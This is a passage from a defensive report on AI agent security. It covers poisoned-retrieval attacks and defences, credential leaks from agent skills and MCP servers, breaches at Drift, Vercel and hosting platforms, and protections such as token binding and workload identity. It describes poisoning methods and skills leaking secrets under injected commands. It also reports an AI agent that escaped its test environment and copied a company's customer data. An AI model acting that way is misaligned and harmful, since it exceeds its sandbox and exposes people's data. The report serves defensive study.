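*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a system that tries to detect poisoning before the agent answers. TRACE calculates how strongly each word in the retrieved passages pushes the model towards beginning an answer. It then looks for influential words that recur in several passages and runs a second check on them. The recurring words are often the attacker's chosen answer, so TRACE can alert the defender and show what the attacker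 wanted the agent to say. At its most sensitive setting, it identified at least part of that answer about 90% of the time on two collections and more than 70% of the time on HotpotQA.

At a more balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of ordinary questions. If poisoned passages affected one question in 1,000, then out of 10,000 questions TRACE would catch about nine of the ten poisoned ones and raise about 1,300 false alarms. An alarm could trigger a slower check, but the shop couldn't send every alarm to a person.

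TRACE raises more false alarms when genuine passages agree. In a small test of 17 questions where several such passages supported the right answer, the rate rose to 39%. TRACE treats agreement between passages as a possible sign of attack, while voting relies on it. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested TRACE only against PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts and five retrieved. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company can't use it on a closed model that it rents over the internet.

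### Newer attacks against the same defences

Chen, Wei and colleagues designed the attack in *Divide and Doubt* against defences that compare documents with each other. They used three open-weight models, planted five texts per question and retrieved five. The table gives average success rates on 100 HotpotQA questions for an attacker without access to the retriever.

| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG | *Divide and Doubt* |
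|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gives the model all five passages | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| TrustRAG | Removes groups of similar passages, then weighs conflicts | 2.3% | 29.0% |
| SeCon-RAG | Combines clustering with a check for conflicts | 2.3% | 26.3% |
| RAGuard | Removes odd wording and unusually close matches to the question | 5.7% | 63.7% |
| Astute RAG | Compares passages with what the model already knows | 48.0% | 63.0% |
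| RobustRAG | Answers from separate passages and counts keywords | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model reason about which passages are useful | 79.0% | 81.3% |
| RAGDefender | Groups passages and compares their similarity | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Keeps a set of passages that don't contradict each other | 92.7% | 92.3% |

The filters that had nearly eliminated PoisonedRAG did much worse against the new attack. TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG still blocked most attempts, so they remain useful, but a defender can't assume that planted texts will resemble one another. An attacker with access to the retriever succeeded more often, 36.3% of the time against TrustRAG and 38.0% against SeCon-RAG. The new attack's advantage was smaller on Natural Questions, where it succeeded 60.6% of the time on average across all the setups, compared with 54.1% for PoisonedRAG.

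RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG did badly even against the old attack. This is consistent with their guarantees, which cover only a limited number of planted passages. Here the attacker could fill all five places, as in the 5–0 vote, which left ReliabilityRAG with false passages that agreed with each other.

Yang and colleagues tested their new attack on a system with the reranker that had cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 34.8%. Their attack succeeded 72.2% of the time on Natural Questions with Llama 3. Adding RobustRAG reduced this only to 69.2%, rewording the customer's question before retrieval reduced it to 63.8%, and adding TrustRAG reduced it to 48.0%. These figures assume that the attacker can study the reranker, which is plausible if it is a public model. Without that access, the attack still succeeded 63.0% of the time.

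That test also used five planted texts and five places. With one planted text, the attack still succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries. Limiting how many texts one person can add therefore reduces the damage, but a single well-placed document is still a serious threat to a system without further defences.

TrustRAG let through 21.8% of PoisonedRAG attacks in Yang and colleagues' tests, about nine times the rate that Chen, Wei and colleagues found. The two sets of tests used different questions and models. The reranker had also already removed many planted texts, which may have left TrustRAG with fewer similar texts to group together. A company should test a filter on its own documents before relying on a published figure.

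### When every planted statement is true

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that uses no false claims. They collected 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and added documents that argued for only one side. Human reviewers checked 252 of the 588 added documents and concluded that the sources supported the claims in all 252.

A separate model scored each answer +1 if it was supporting, 0 if neutral and −1 if opposing, and the researchers averaged the scores. When the added documents, which were all true, made up an average of 18.9% of the debate documents on a topic, the same questions produced an average score of +0.373 if the documents argued in favour and −0.325 if they argued against. At a share of 6.4%, the averages were still +0.115 and −0.129. Those experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, and four models from other developers also shifted in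 the direction of the added documents.

Fact-checking can't stop this attack, because the documents contain no false claims. A filter for outliers may also miss them, since they are on topic and written normally. Voting among the retrieved passages would make matters worse if most of them came from one side, because the side with more documents would win.

Yang, Dong and colleagues' defence balances the documents the model receives. A small classifier labels each retrieved document by its position on the question, and the system gives the model two in favour, two against and one neutral. It also adds an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on both sides. At the highest share, this brought the scores to +0.024 and +0.019, neither clearly different from zero. The instruction alone left them at +0.256 and −0.291, since it can't supply arguments the model hasn't received. Classifying 20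 documents added about 1.5% to answer-generation time on a GPU, or 16% on a CPU.

The method suits questions on which reasonable people disagree. It would be harmful for the refund window, where two documents that list 60 days and two that list 600 would give the false figure equal standing. Before applying such a quota, a system has to decide whether the question has a correct answer, so an attacker would benefit from making a settled matter look disputed.

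### Cleaning up

Once the shop discovers the 600-day figure, staff should first save a copy of the altered help page and its edit history as evidence. They then need to find any other planted texts, using a tracing method or at least a search well beyond the top few results. They should restore the last correct version of the edited page rather than delete it, because deleting it would leave the agent with no returns policy. If the attacker used an employee's account, the shop must also lock him out so that he can't make the change again.

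**Copies** can outlast the original. The retriever searches an index of passages and embeddings, which may contain the old text until the software rebuilds the index. The false figure may also be in cached answers, backups, a translated version of the page, or old support tickets that the agent uses as examples. The shop should search for the figure as well as the document's name. Afterwards, staff should ask the agent the original question in several wordings to check that no remaining text produces the wrong answer.

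**Derived memories** are harder to find because the agent may have shortened or rephrased the falsehood. A note might say only that a customer "qualifies for an extended return". Deleting one poisoned note may not be enough, because the agent may have written others from it. To trace them, the shop needs a record of which documents and earlier notes were in the context when the agent wrote each one. It can then delete or check every note that came from the altered page. Without such a record, the safest choice may be to restore a copy of the memory from before the page was altered, even though this loses some harmless notes.

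**Actions already taken** need a separate review, since correcting the data doesn't bring back any money. If the log stores the version of each document that the agent used, staff can list every refund decision made with the altered page in the context. Some of those refunds were correct, because the real policy also covered a customer whose blender arrived damaged 40 days earlier. Staff need to examine the refunds for damaged goods between 60 and 600 days old. If the false entry had instead shortened the refund window, the shop would have to look for customers whom the agent wrongly turned away, and no payment record would list them.

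## How agents' credentials are exposed and stolen

A thief who copies the shop's payment token can use it without going through the agent or its model. The risk of theft depends on how many copies of the token exist and who can read them.

There are usually several copies of an agent's token, and a thief needs only one. For example, a shop's developer might generate the token on the payment service's website and save it in a file on her laptop so that she can test the agent. She then pastes it into the settings page of the company that hosts the agent. Later, while looking for a bug, she has the software print the token, and the output is saved in a log.

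### Where agents keep their credentials

Developers often put credentials in configuration files. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), many tools that agents reach through MCP need an API key, a long-lived credential that a developer generates by hand, because the service behind the tool doesn't support OAuth. The official MCP servers (the programs that provide the tools) for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took such keys from the command that started them or from environment variables. The application running the agent often filled in the command or variables from a configuration file. If the application doesn't protect that file, other programs on the same computer can read the keys.

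Environment variables are named settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Storing a key in one keeps it out of the program's code, but the program and anything it launches can usually read it. Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that coding agents inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, such as a GitHub token, a cloud login or a key for publishing software packages. An agent asked to fix a typo may therefore hold a credential that can release a new version of the product.

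An agent that runs in the cloud needs its environment variables there, so the hosting company keeps a copy. The company normally encrypts them, but its systems have to decrypt them whenever the agent starts. An intruder who takes over those systems may be able to decrypt them too.

When a company buys an agent from a vendor and connects it through OAuth, the vendor stores the access and refresh tokens. The customer sees a single grant on its settings page, but the vendor may hold similar tokens for hundreds of other companies, and one break-in can expose them all.

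People who use an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in a browser also have a credential that a thief can copy, called a session cookie. The service gives the browser this cookie after they log in, and the browser sends it with each request so that they don't have to log in again. Someone with a working copy can often use the account without the password or the code from the user's phone.

Credentials can also end up in the model's context, for example when a tool prints a token and the scaffolding adds the tool's output to the context. The token may then be saved in conversation histories and logs, and anyone who can get the agent to repeat earlier text may be able to obtain it.

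### Skills that print their secrets

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on credentials in the context. A skill is a package that equips an agent for a new job, with written instructions for the model and often scripts for the agent to run. The study examined 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the public marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026.

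The researchers first searched the skills' instructions and code for risky handling of credentials, which left 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated copy of the coding agent Claude Code, stocked with fake credentials that carried unique markers. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on material that contained an injected command to reveal credentials. Of the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously, they cleared 907 because those skills sent a credential only where their stated job required it.

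That left 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. The researchers judged 83 of these skills to be deliberately malicious, including one that advertised weather forecasts and sent the user's credential file to a stranger. Careless developers wrote the other 437, which accounted for 1,371 of the issues.

| What careless developers did | Issues | Share of careless issues | Skills affected |
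|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials in logs, debugging messages or other output | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
| Wrote credentials into published code, documentation or settings | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
| Passed credentials in commands or web addresses | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Left credentials in temporary files or command histories | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

Exposed output makes up 59% of the issues if those in malicious skills are included. It is common because programmers routinely print values while testing a script and forget to remove the line. A person who runs the script sees the output on their own screen, but when an agent runs it, the scaffolding captures the output for the model, which needs it to tell whether the script worked. One skill for Google's office software printed its access and refresh tokens, and the researchers confirmed in their sandbox that an injected command could retrieve them.

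An attacker still needs a way to get a token out of the context, such as a leaked log, a shared conversation or an injected command. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 met the researchers' threshold for a leak only in the runs with an injected command. The study therefore measures how many skills would let an attacker steal a token, and does not count actual thefts from careless skills.

Credentials in published code are easier to steal, because anyone who downloads the skill has them. Of the skills with credentials in their code, 72% had signs of AI-assisted programming in their development history. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants make this practice more common, but they give no comparable figure for skills without leaks, and by 2026 much ordinary code was also AI-assisted.

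After the researchers reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials in the code. But the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects. Deleting a key from a file doesn't cancel it. Only the service that issued the key can cancel it, usually when the key's owner asks.

The 3.1% rate applies to one marketplace and counts a skill with no users the same as a popular one. It may also be too low, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in any depth and could miss a credential that the program copied to another variable before sending it.

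### What the MCP and GitHub counts measure

Ganesan, like other writers on agent security, cites figures from a survey of MCP servers and a count of secrets on GitHub to support the claim that agents rely on poorly protected keys.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) is a study of MCP server credentials by Astrix Security, which sells protection for machine credentials. Skverer downloaded the introductory documentation (README files) of 5,205 GitHub projects and had a language model classify the credentials each file mentioned. About 88% of the servers needed a credential. About 53% relied on long-lived API keys or personal access tokens, which their owners rarely replace, while 8.5% used OAuth.

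The model could not tell which kind of credential another 26.4% of the servers used. Among the servers it could classify, about 86% used static credentials and 14% used OAuth. The sample is also smaller than the headline figure, because Skverer found that about 30% of the downloaded projects were not real servers. Skverer estimates that the servers collected make up 19% of about 20,000 on GitHub, which would be roughly 3,800.

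The survey also found that 79% of servers using API keys read them from environment variables, but this doesn't establish that their users store the keys carelessly. Astrix's own protective tool, for example, fetches a key from an encrypted store and then passes it to the server in an environment variable. A researcher can learn from documentation what a server requires, but not where a particular company keeps the key before the server starts. Skverer collected the figures more than a year ago, when MCP was less than a year old.

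GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, scanned the changes that developers published on GitHub during 2025 and found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*). The number of published changes rose by 43% over the same period, so developers leaked slightly fewer secrets per change.

Secrets for AI services did outpace that growth, rising by 81% to 1,275,105, and eight of the ten fastest-growing categories were tied to AI. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP, and it attributes many of them to setup guides that tell developers to paste keys into such files. It confirmed that 2,117 of the secrets (8.8%) were valid. The number a thief could use may be higher, because GitGuardian can't check every type of secret automatically.

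Secrets appeared in 3.2% of changes written with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the gap simply on the tool, because a person still decides what to accept and publish. The projects may also differ, since a developer building an agent has more keys to leak than one editing a website's text.

Credentials are also exposed in private code and workplace tools. GitGuardian found that private repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and that about 28% of incidents began outside code, in places such as Slack or support tickets. Many secrets also remain usable for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

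### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

In August 2025, an attacker used OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, a chat agent for company websites, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce is a widely used system for customer records, and Drift needs access to it to look up and save details of the people it talks to. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the tokens that gave Drift this access.

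*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's security teams, describes the attack. The thefts began as early as August 8 and continued until at least August 18. The attacker ran database queries that exported large amounts of data, including user details, customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases.

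He then searched the exported data for passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data service Snowflake, according to Google's investigators, who concluded that his main purpose was to harvest credentials. Support cases often contain passwords because customers and staff paste them in while trying to fix an urgent problem. One stolen token could therefore give him access to systems that had no connection with Drift.

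The attacker had the chat agent's access without having to talk to the agent, so a full review of Drift's conversations would have found no sign of the attack. Salesforce received valid tokens and returned the data those tokens allowed Drift to read. The attack did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

The attacker deleted his query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, and Larsen and colleagues advised customers to check them for unusual activity by the account that Drift used. Some of the requests came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates and that a sales chat agent has no obvious reason to use. Each company could also ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attacker had run on its data.

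On August 20, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. These steps ended Drift's access but did not invalidate the passwords and keys in the stolen data. In its advisory, Google told customers to find and replace those.

Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On August 28, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift, so the attacker could not use them to read email in other accounts in the same organization. Google revoked those tokens and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored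 in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

WorkOS, a company that sells login software, says more than 700 Salesforce environments were affected. It includes Google in its examples, but Larsen and colleagues state that Google was not a Drift customer.

### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

Companies had chosen to use Drift, but the attacker who breached Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, got in through an AI tool that a single employee used.

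The tool came from Context.ai, which found and stopped an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment in March 2026. According to its *Security Update*, the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one affected customer, and closed the environment along with the consumer product that ran there. Context.ai learned only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its consumer users and had apparently used one.

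According to Vercel's security bulletin (Vercel, 2026), the attacker used his access to Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account at Vercel, and used that to enter the employee's Vercel account. He then moved into Vercel's internal systems, listed customers' environment variables and decrypted some of them. Vercel does not explain how he turned the tool's access into control of the whole Google account.

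The variables he decrypted were ones customers had not marked as "sensitive". Vercel protects marked variables so that nobody can read their values again, but its systems can turn unmarked ones back into plain text. Vercel warned that the unmarked variables might still contain API keys, tokens, database passwords and signing keys, and told customers to replace them.

The attacker used an AI tool's access to one person's account to obtain credentials belonging to Vercel's customers. The bulletin does not report what the attacker did with them. The attacker could have stolen the database password of an agent hosted on Vercel this way, even if the agent's owner had never heard of Context.ai.

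Vercel had traced the attack to Context.ai by April 19. Its staff then searched a wider set of logs, including records of when anyone read an environment variable. They found a few more victims, plus some accounts with signs of compromise that appeared unrelated to this incident. Vercel also worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to confirm that the attacker had not tampered with Vercel's published software packages. It closed the incident on October 16.

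According to Vercel, the compromise of Context.ai's Google application may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. Vercel urged administrators to check whether anyone in their company had connected the application. It also warned that deleting an account or project is not enough after such a theft, because the stolen secrets may still open other systems. Similarly, closing Context.ai's servers didn't necessarily cut off access, because a service may keep accepting an OAuth grant after the application goes offline.

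### Hosting platforms in autumn 2026

In October 2026, attackers targeted at least nine platforms that store keys for AI developers, according to a count by the security firm Wiz cited in KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026). Most of the losses victims have reported so far are bills for model usage, although the attackers often reached credentials that could be used for much more.

**OpenCode**, which makes a coding agent, offers an optional service called Console that stores a team's API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an intruder reached an old system on the night of October 16 and may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of Console's users. The breach did not affect keys stored only in the coding agent on users' own computers.

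This breach put paid model usage at risk, not the agent's access to code or files. Users reported charges they had not run up, including $281 on one OpenAI key and $1,700 in total for another user. OpenCode did not confirm that anyone had copied or used a key. A team could set a budget in Console, but Console can count only the requests that pass through it, so the budget would not have stopped a thief from sending a stolen key directly to the model provider. Deleting the key from Console would not have stopped the thief either.

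OpenCode linked the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack" but did not explain the connection. In such an attack, someone collects large numbers of a model's answers to train a rival model. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic reported in September that the laboratories behind such campaigns used stolen logins and API keys, among other methods. Criminals also resell model access to people who want it cheaply.

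**Railway**, a hosting company, lost a much wider range of secrets. Its first notice (Cooper, 2026, *Security Disclosure*) described the attack as probably one of a series against platform companies, with AI model providers as the eventual target. Railway asked those providers to revoke the keys at once and told all its customers to replace every variable they had stored.

The attacker first broke into Railway at 07:28 UTC on October 20, and its engineers noticed him six and a half hours later, according to Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*. He obtained and decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026) reports $740,000 in charges for model usage on the stolen AI keys. The variables could also include database passwords, which would have remained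 usable if a customer replaced only the AI keys.

At Zeabur, a smaller platform, the intruder used the company's own leaked credentials. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the intruder read about 3.2 million variable records from 321,810 accounts on October 14 and 15. Zeabur's administrator tokens had no expiry date, and the company hadn't changed them since January 2024, even when it replaced other credentials after a breach in August. The intruder reached everything customers had stored as variables, but Heaton doesn't report how the intruder used it. Zeabur is closing by the end of the year.

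**Northflank**, another hosting company, told customers on October 30 to assume that the attacker had decrypted all their environment variables. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) quotes a later company update saying that users had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. The reported misuse was again of paid AI models, but the breach exposed any key a customer had stored, whatever service it was for. Northflank had not revealed how many customers were affected or how the attacker got in.

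Two days later, **Trigger.dev**, which runs background tasks and AI agents for developers, disclosed that an attacker had read some customers' environment variables. The short notice (Allam, 2026, *Security Disclosure*) does not specify what the variables contained or whether anyone used them. The attacker may have gained the agents' access to other services, their access to models, or both.

**WorkOS** attributes its October 30 incident to a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped from its test environment (*Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, 2026). The agent found an internal sales tool exposed to the internet and logged in with a weak, predictable credential that developers had meant only for local testing. The incident was not a theft of stored tokens, although it looked like one at first.

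The agent took business contact details, account histories and summaries of customer conversations. It did not steal another agent's access or any model usage. The first break-in happened on October 25, but WorkOS did not notice until October 30, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. By then the agent had finished copying records in bulk. The researcher later came forward and confirmed deleting the data.

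Owners can prevent only some of these exposures on their own. A developer can keep keys out of published code, but she can't fix a hosting company's servers. She can still limit what each stored key permits and prepare to replace it quickly.

### Stolen browser sessions

An infostealer is malware that searches a computer for passwords, cookies and keys and sends them to its operator. Criminals sell the stolen data in bundles called logs, with one folder for each infected machine, and give some logs away to attract subscribers.

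Okta, which sells login and identity software, searched a free collection of logs from 5,871 machines in 162 countries for credentials that would give access to AI services. A criminal had posted the collection on the messaging service Telegram on August 2. Okta published its analysis in *Signing in without actually signing in*, which The Hacker News covered on September 9 in *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026).

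The collection contained 561 different login cookies for Anthropic's services from 404 machines, and 164 of those cookies had not yet expired. It also contained 32 login cookies for the coding tool Cursor, of which 16 were unexpired. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them set by OpenAI. A thief can't read the contents of an encrypted token but may still be able to use it, because the service may accept an exact copy.

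Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held session tokens related to AI. This conclusion depends on counting Google's tokens, which appeared on 4,144 machines, or about 71%. Google uses the same login for email, documents and its AI products, so many of those machines' users may never have used an AI service. The Anthropic and Cursor figures are smaller but much clearer evidence of AI use.

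A stolen token may also fail before it expires, because providers can end a session early and some companies accept logins only from approved networks. But criminals have browsers designed to imitate the victim's and can route their traffic through other locations, so a stolen session won't always look unusual to the service.

A stolen session can be worth more than a stolen API key. A key for a language model mainly lets the thief run the model at the owner's expense, while a session gives access to the user's account. The thief may then be able to read past conversations and use any service the owner has connected to the assistant, such as a mailbox. Okta did not measure how many of the accounts had such connections.

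The same collection contained only 24 API keys that still worked, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, but a thief could download them for free in August 2026. Even one stolen key can be expensive. Okta cites a company that lost $600,000 in AI credits through one. Spending caps and tokens tied to one device would limit such losses.

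## Detecting stolen credentials and limiting their use

A refund request sent with a stolen token looks valid and leaves no trace in the agent's own logs, so only the circumstances of the request can reveal the theft.

### What a service can see

The payment service can record each request's network address, client software, time and content, as well as the number of requests. The shop's agent always sends from the same server and asks for one refund at a time, shortly after a customer has written in. A thief who connects from another country and downloads the full list of payments breaks that pattern in several ways.

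Some of these signs are easier to fake than others. Larsen and colleagues published 20 IP addresses and four client names linked to the thefts from Drift's customers in August 2025. Eighteen of the addresses belonged to the Tor network, and the other two belonged to the cloud companies DigitalOcean and Amazon, where many legitimate agents also run. Two of the client names were distinctive, but the other two were the defaults of common Python libraries, which legitimate programs also send. The sender supplies the client name as text, so a careful thief can copy the real agent's.

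The requests are harder to disguise, because the thief has to request the data he wants to steal. The Drift attacker first counted each company's records and later requested up to 10,000 support cases in a single query. A sales chat agent would normally look up only the person it is talking to.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, would require identity systems to watch for unusual locations, devices and "velocity". A token that appears in London and then in Singapore ten minutes later would be a velocity anomaly. The draft also calls for tamper-resistant logs and an immediate alert when a token appears at a service it was not issued for.

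### Agents that look like their users

Tools for detecting hijacked accounts flag behaviour that is unusual for a person. An employee works mostly in the daytime, uses one or two devices and opens perhaps a hundred records a day. An agent and a thief's script can both make thousands of requests an hour from a data centre at night. If the alarm threshold is low, the agent will set it off every night, but a patient thief can stay below a threshold high enough to let the agent work.

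Detection is harder still when the agent uses a person's account. In its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), a group at the OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains widely used login standards, calls credential sharing the most pressing threat to agent systems. People give an agent their own password, API key or session cookie, and the logs then record its actions as theirs. Members reported that AI assistants at private equity firms read email and files under a partner's login during acquisitions, and that agents at insurers decided claims while logged in as human adjusters.

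If an agent that shares a person's account does something harmful, an investigator can't tell from the logs whether the person or the agent did it. Sharing also makes the account harder to protect, because unusual behaviour is much harder for software to detect once the account's normal activity includes the agent's.

The group relies on its members' observations rather than a survey, so its evidence doesn't establish how common the practice is. But NIST's *Back to the Future*, a staff post based partly on public comments, also describes credential sharing as a common way to give agents access.

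The group's main recommendation is to give every agent its own credential, linked to the person or company it acts for. Each log entry should identify the agent, the person who authorised it and the grant that allowed the action. This could make a stolen credential easier to spot when it belongs to an agent with a narrow job than when it belongs to a person. The shop's agent uses one server and makes only a few kinds of request, so a sudden download of every payment is suspicious at any hour. A research assistant reads whatever its task requires, so its normal activity doesn't follow a narrow pattern.

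Some companies also inspect the traffic between agents and their tools, but the OpenID group found that this inspection can miss some of it. A connection can begin as ordinary web traffic and then switch to WebSocket, a channel that stays open in both directions. Inspection software built for ordinary web requests can't check what passes through that channel.

### How long a stolen token works

The exposure window is the time from the theft of a credential until it expires or someone revokes it, whichever comes first:

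exposure window = min(time of expiry, time of revocation) − time of theft

The first known use of the stolen Drift tokens was on August 8, 2025, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on August 20. The attackers therefore had usable tokens for at least 12 days, counting from the first known use rather than the earlier theft. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that attackers had access to its development platform between March and June and stole the tokens. If they had the tokens by June 30, they could use them for at least 51 days.

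The usual advice is to make tokens expire quickly. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour, and the OpenID group recommends minutes for most agent tasks. The group also reports that some production systems keep four-month tokens in a vault for agents to use.

Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough in the Drift case. If the tokens had lasted one hour, an attacker who copied only an access token at noon on August 8 would have lost access by 1 p.m. But an attacker who also had the refresh token could have used it to get a new access token every hour, 288 times in 12 days. Cutting the lifetime to 30 minutes would only have doubled the number of renewals.

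When a thief has both tokens, the window depends mainly on how soon someone revokes the refresh token:

exposure window ≤ (time of refresh-token revocation − time of theft) + access-token lifetime

The last term is there because many services check an access token's signature and expiry time without consulting a central list. Galluzzo and Regenscheid point out that such services can't always cancel a token early. A short lifetime therefore helps after the defender discovers the theft. If tokens last one hour instead of four months, the thief keeps access for at most another hour instead of possibly months.

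A company could avoid refresh tokens by requiring someone to log in again whenever the access token expires. The draft suggests this for high-risk systems, but an agent that works overnight has nobody available to log in. For refresh tokens used by software, Galluzzo and Regenscheid instead recommend monitoring for compromise and accepting requests only from registered devices or addresses.

Quick revocation also requires a way to cut off only the agent. The OpenID group wants a "kill switch" that disables one agent without affecting its owner's account or other agents. If the shop's agent logs in as the manager, shutting it out also locks out the manager, which staff may hesitate to do on suspicion alone.

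Customers may also need to act after the revocation, so they need to know about the theft. On August 20, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the notice did not mention the token theft. Google warned the public on August 26. For those six days, a customer relying on public notices had no clear reason to replace the passwords in its support cases, although the attacker might already have had them.

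### Narrower scopes

A narrow scope limits what a thief can do during the exposure window, though it does not shorten the window. If Drift could have worked without access to support cases, a grant limited to contacts and sales leads would have kept the attacker out of those cases, where he looked for passwords.

Ordinary scopes are often too coarse to express a rule such as the shop's $200 limit. A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an application request permission in more detail, for example to refund up to $200 per order. The payment service can then enforce the limit itself, including on requests that bypass the agent. This works only if the service supports the standard and someone chooses the limits well. A cap of $200 per refund still lets a thief issue a hundred refunds of $199, so the shop would also want a cap on the daily total.

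### Key-bound tokens

Expiry and scopes limit the damage a thief can do with a stolen token. Key-bound tokens are meant to be useless to a thief from the start, and the main standard for them is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP).

The agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a signature proving it holds the private key. The issuing service ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key. For every later request, the software signs a short statement of the web address, request type and time with the private key. The receiving service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce that signature, and can't reuse an old signed statement for a different request.

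If a token only works with a private key, many tokens stolen from log files, chat histories and published code would be useless, because the key does not appear there. This does not help if the developer stores the key in the same file as the token, because the thief will copy both. Secure hardware can prevent the key from being copied by making signatures without releasing it. Malware on the same machine may still be able to get signatures from the hardware, but it has to stay on that machine to keep using the token.

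A similar protection is emerging for browser sessions, which infostealers now copy in bulk. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe Device Bound Session Credentials, which tie a login session to a key on the user's device. A copied cookie should then stop working on the thief's computer. Both the website and the browser have to support the method.

### Workload identity

An agent with workload identity doesn't need a stored key. The platform running the agent confirms which program it is and where it is running, then gives it a short-lived, signed identity document. The agent presents this document directly to a service or trades it for an access token. SPIFFE, a widely used standard for workload identity, was designed for cloud software before agents became common.

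An agent that uses workload identity has no permanent password that someone could leave in a configuration file or paste into a hosting company's settings page. With it, the intruders would have found less on hosting platforms in autumn 2026. But an attacker who takes over the agent's server can request identity documents as the agent. Workload identity also works only if every service the agent calls accepts those documents. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation group complained that most providers of language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys for direct access. Companies that wanted to keep those keys away from agents had to put a gateway between the agents and the providers.

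Ganesan adds that workload identity works poorly on developers' laptops and does not account for a human approver. It can prove that a request came from the shop's refund agent, but not that anyone at the shop approved the refund.

### The authorisation rules of MCP

When an agent uses many tools, a dishonest tool provider might try the token it receives on another service. The current MCP rules, published on July 28 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), address this by tying each token to one server. The agent's software must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token not issued for it. If the shop connects its agent to a parcel tracker and a payment server, the parcel tracker can't use the token it receives at the payment server.

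The rules also forbid a server from passing the agent's token on to other services. The server must get its own token for each service, according to a summary of the requirements by the AI company TinyFish. Otherwise, the final service could not tell who was really calling, and one token would give access to every service in the chain.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July revision as "a decisive security-hardening pass". But the basic requirement to name the server dates from June 2025, and WorkOS reports that developers still often leave the name out. The protection also works only if the service that issues the tokens supports it.

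Authorisation in MCP is optional. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the agent's application should take their credentials from the environment instead of using MCP authorisation. Other programs may be able to read them there. A thief can still use a stolen token at the one server that accepts it, unless the token is also bound to a key. In March, the OpenID group described MCP extensions for DPoP and workload identity as drafts under development.

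The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension addresses a different risk, which is that employees may connect agents to company data without anyone else knowing. An employee logs in through the company's identity provider, the system that handles its logins. If the provider allows the agent to use a given MCP server, it issues a signed statement that the agent's software exchanges for an access token. According to Model Context Protocol, employees no longer have to authorise each service themselves, and administrators can see and control which servers people use. A similar control over other kinds of connections might have helped Vercel, where the breach began with a tool that one employee used. The extension doesn't protect a token after the agent has received it.

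### Keeping the secret away from the model

A developer can keep a token out of the model's context by storing it in a vault that the agent can't access. The agent requests a call to a named service, and trusted software adds the token to the outgoing call.

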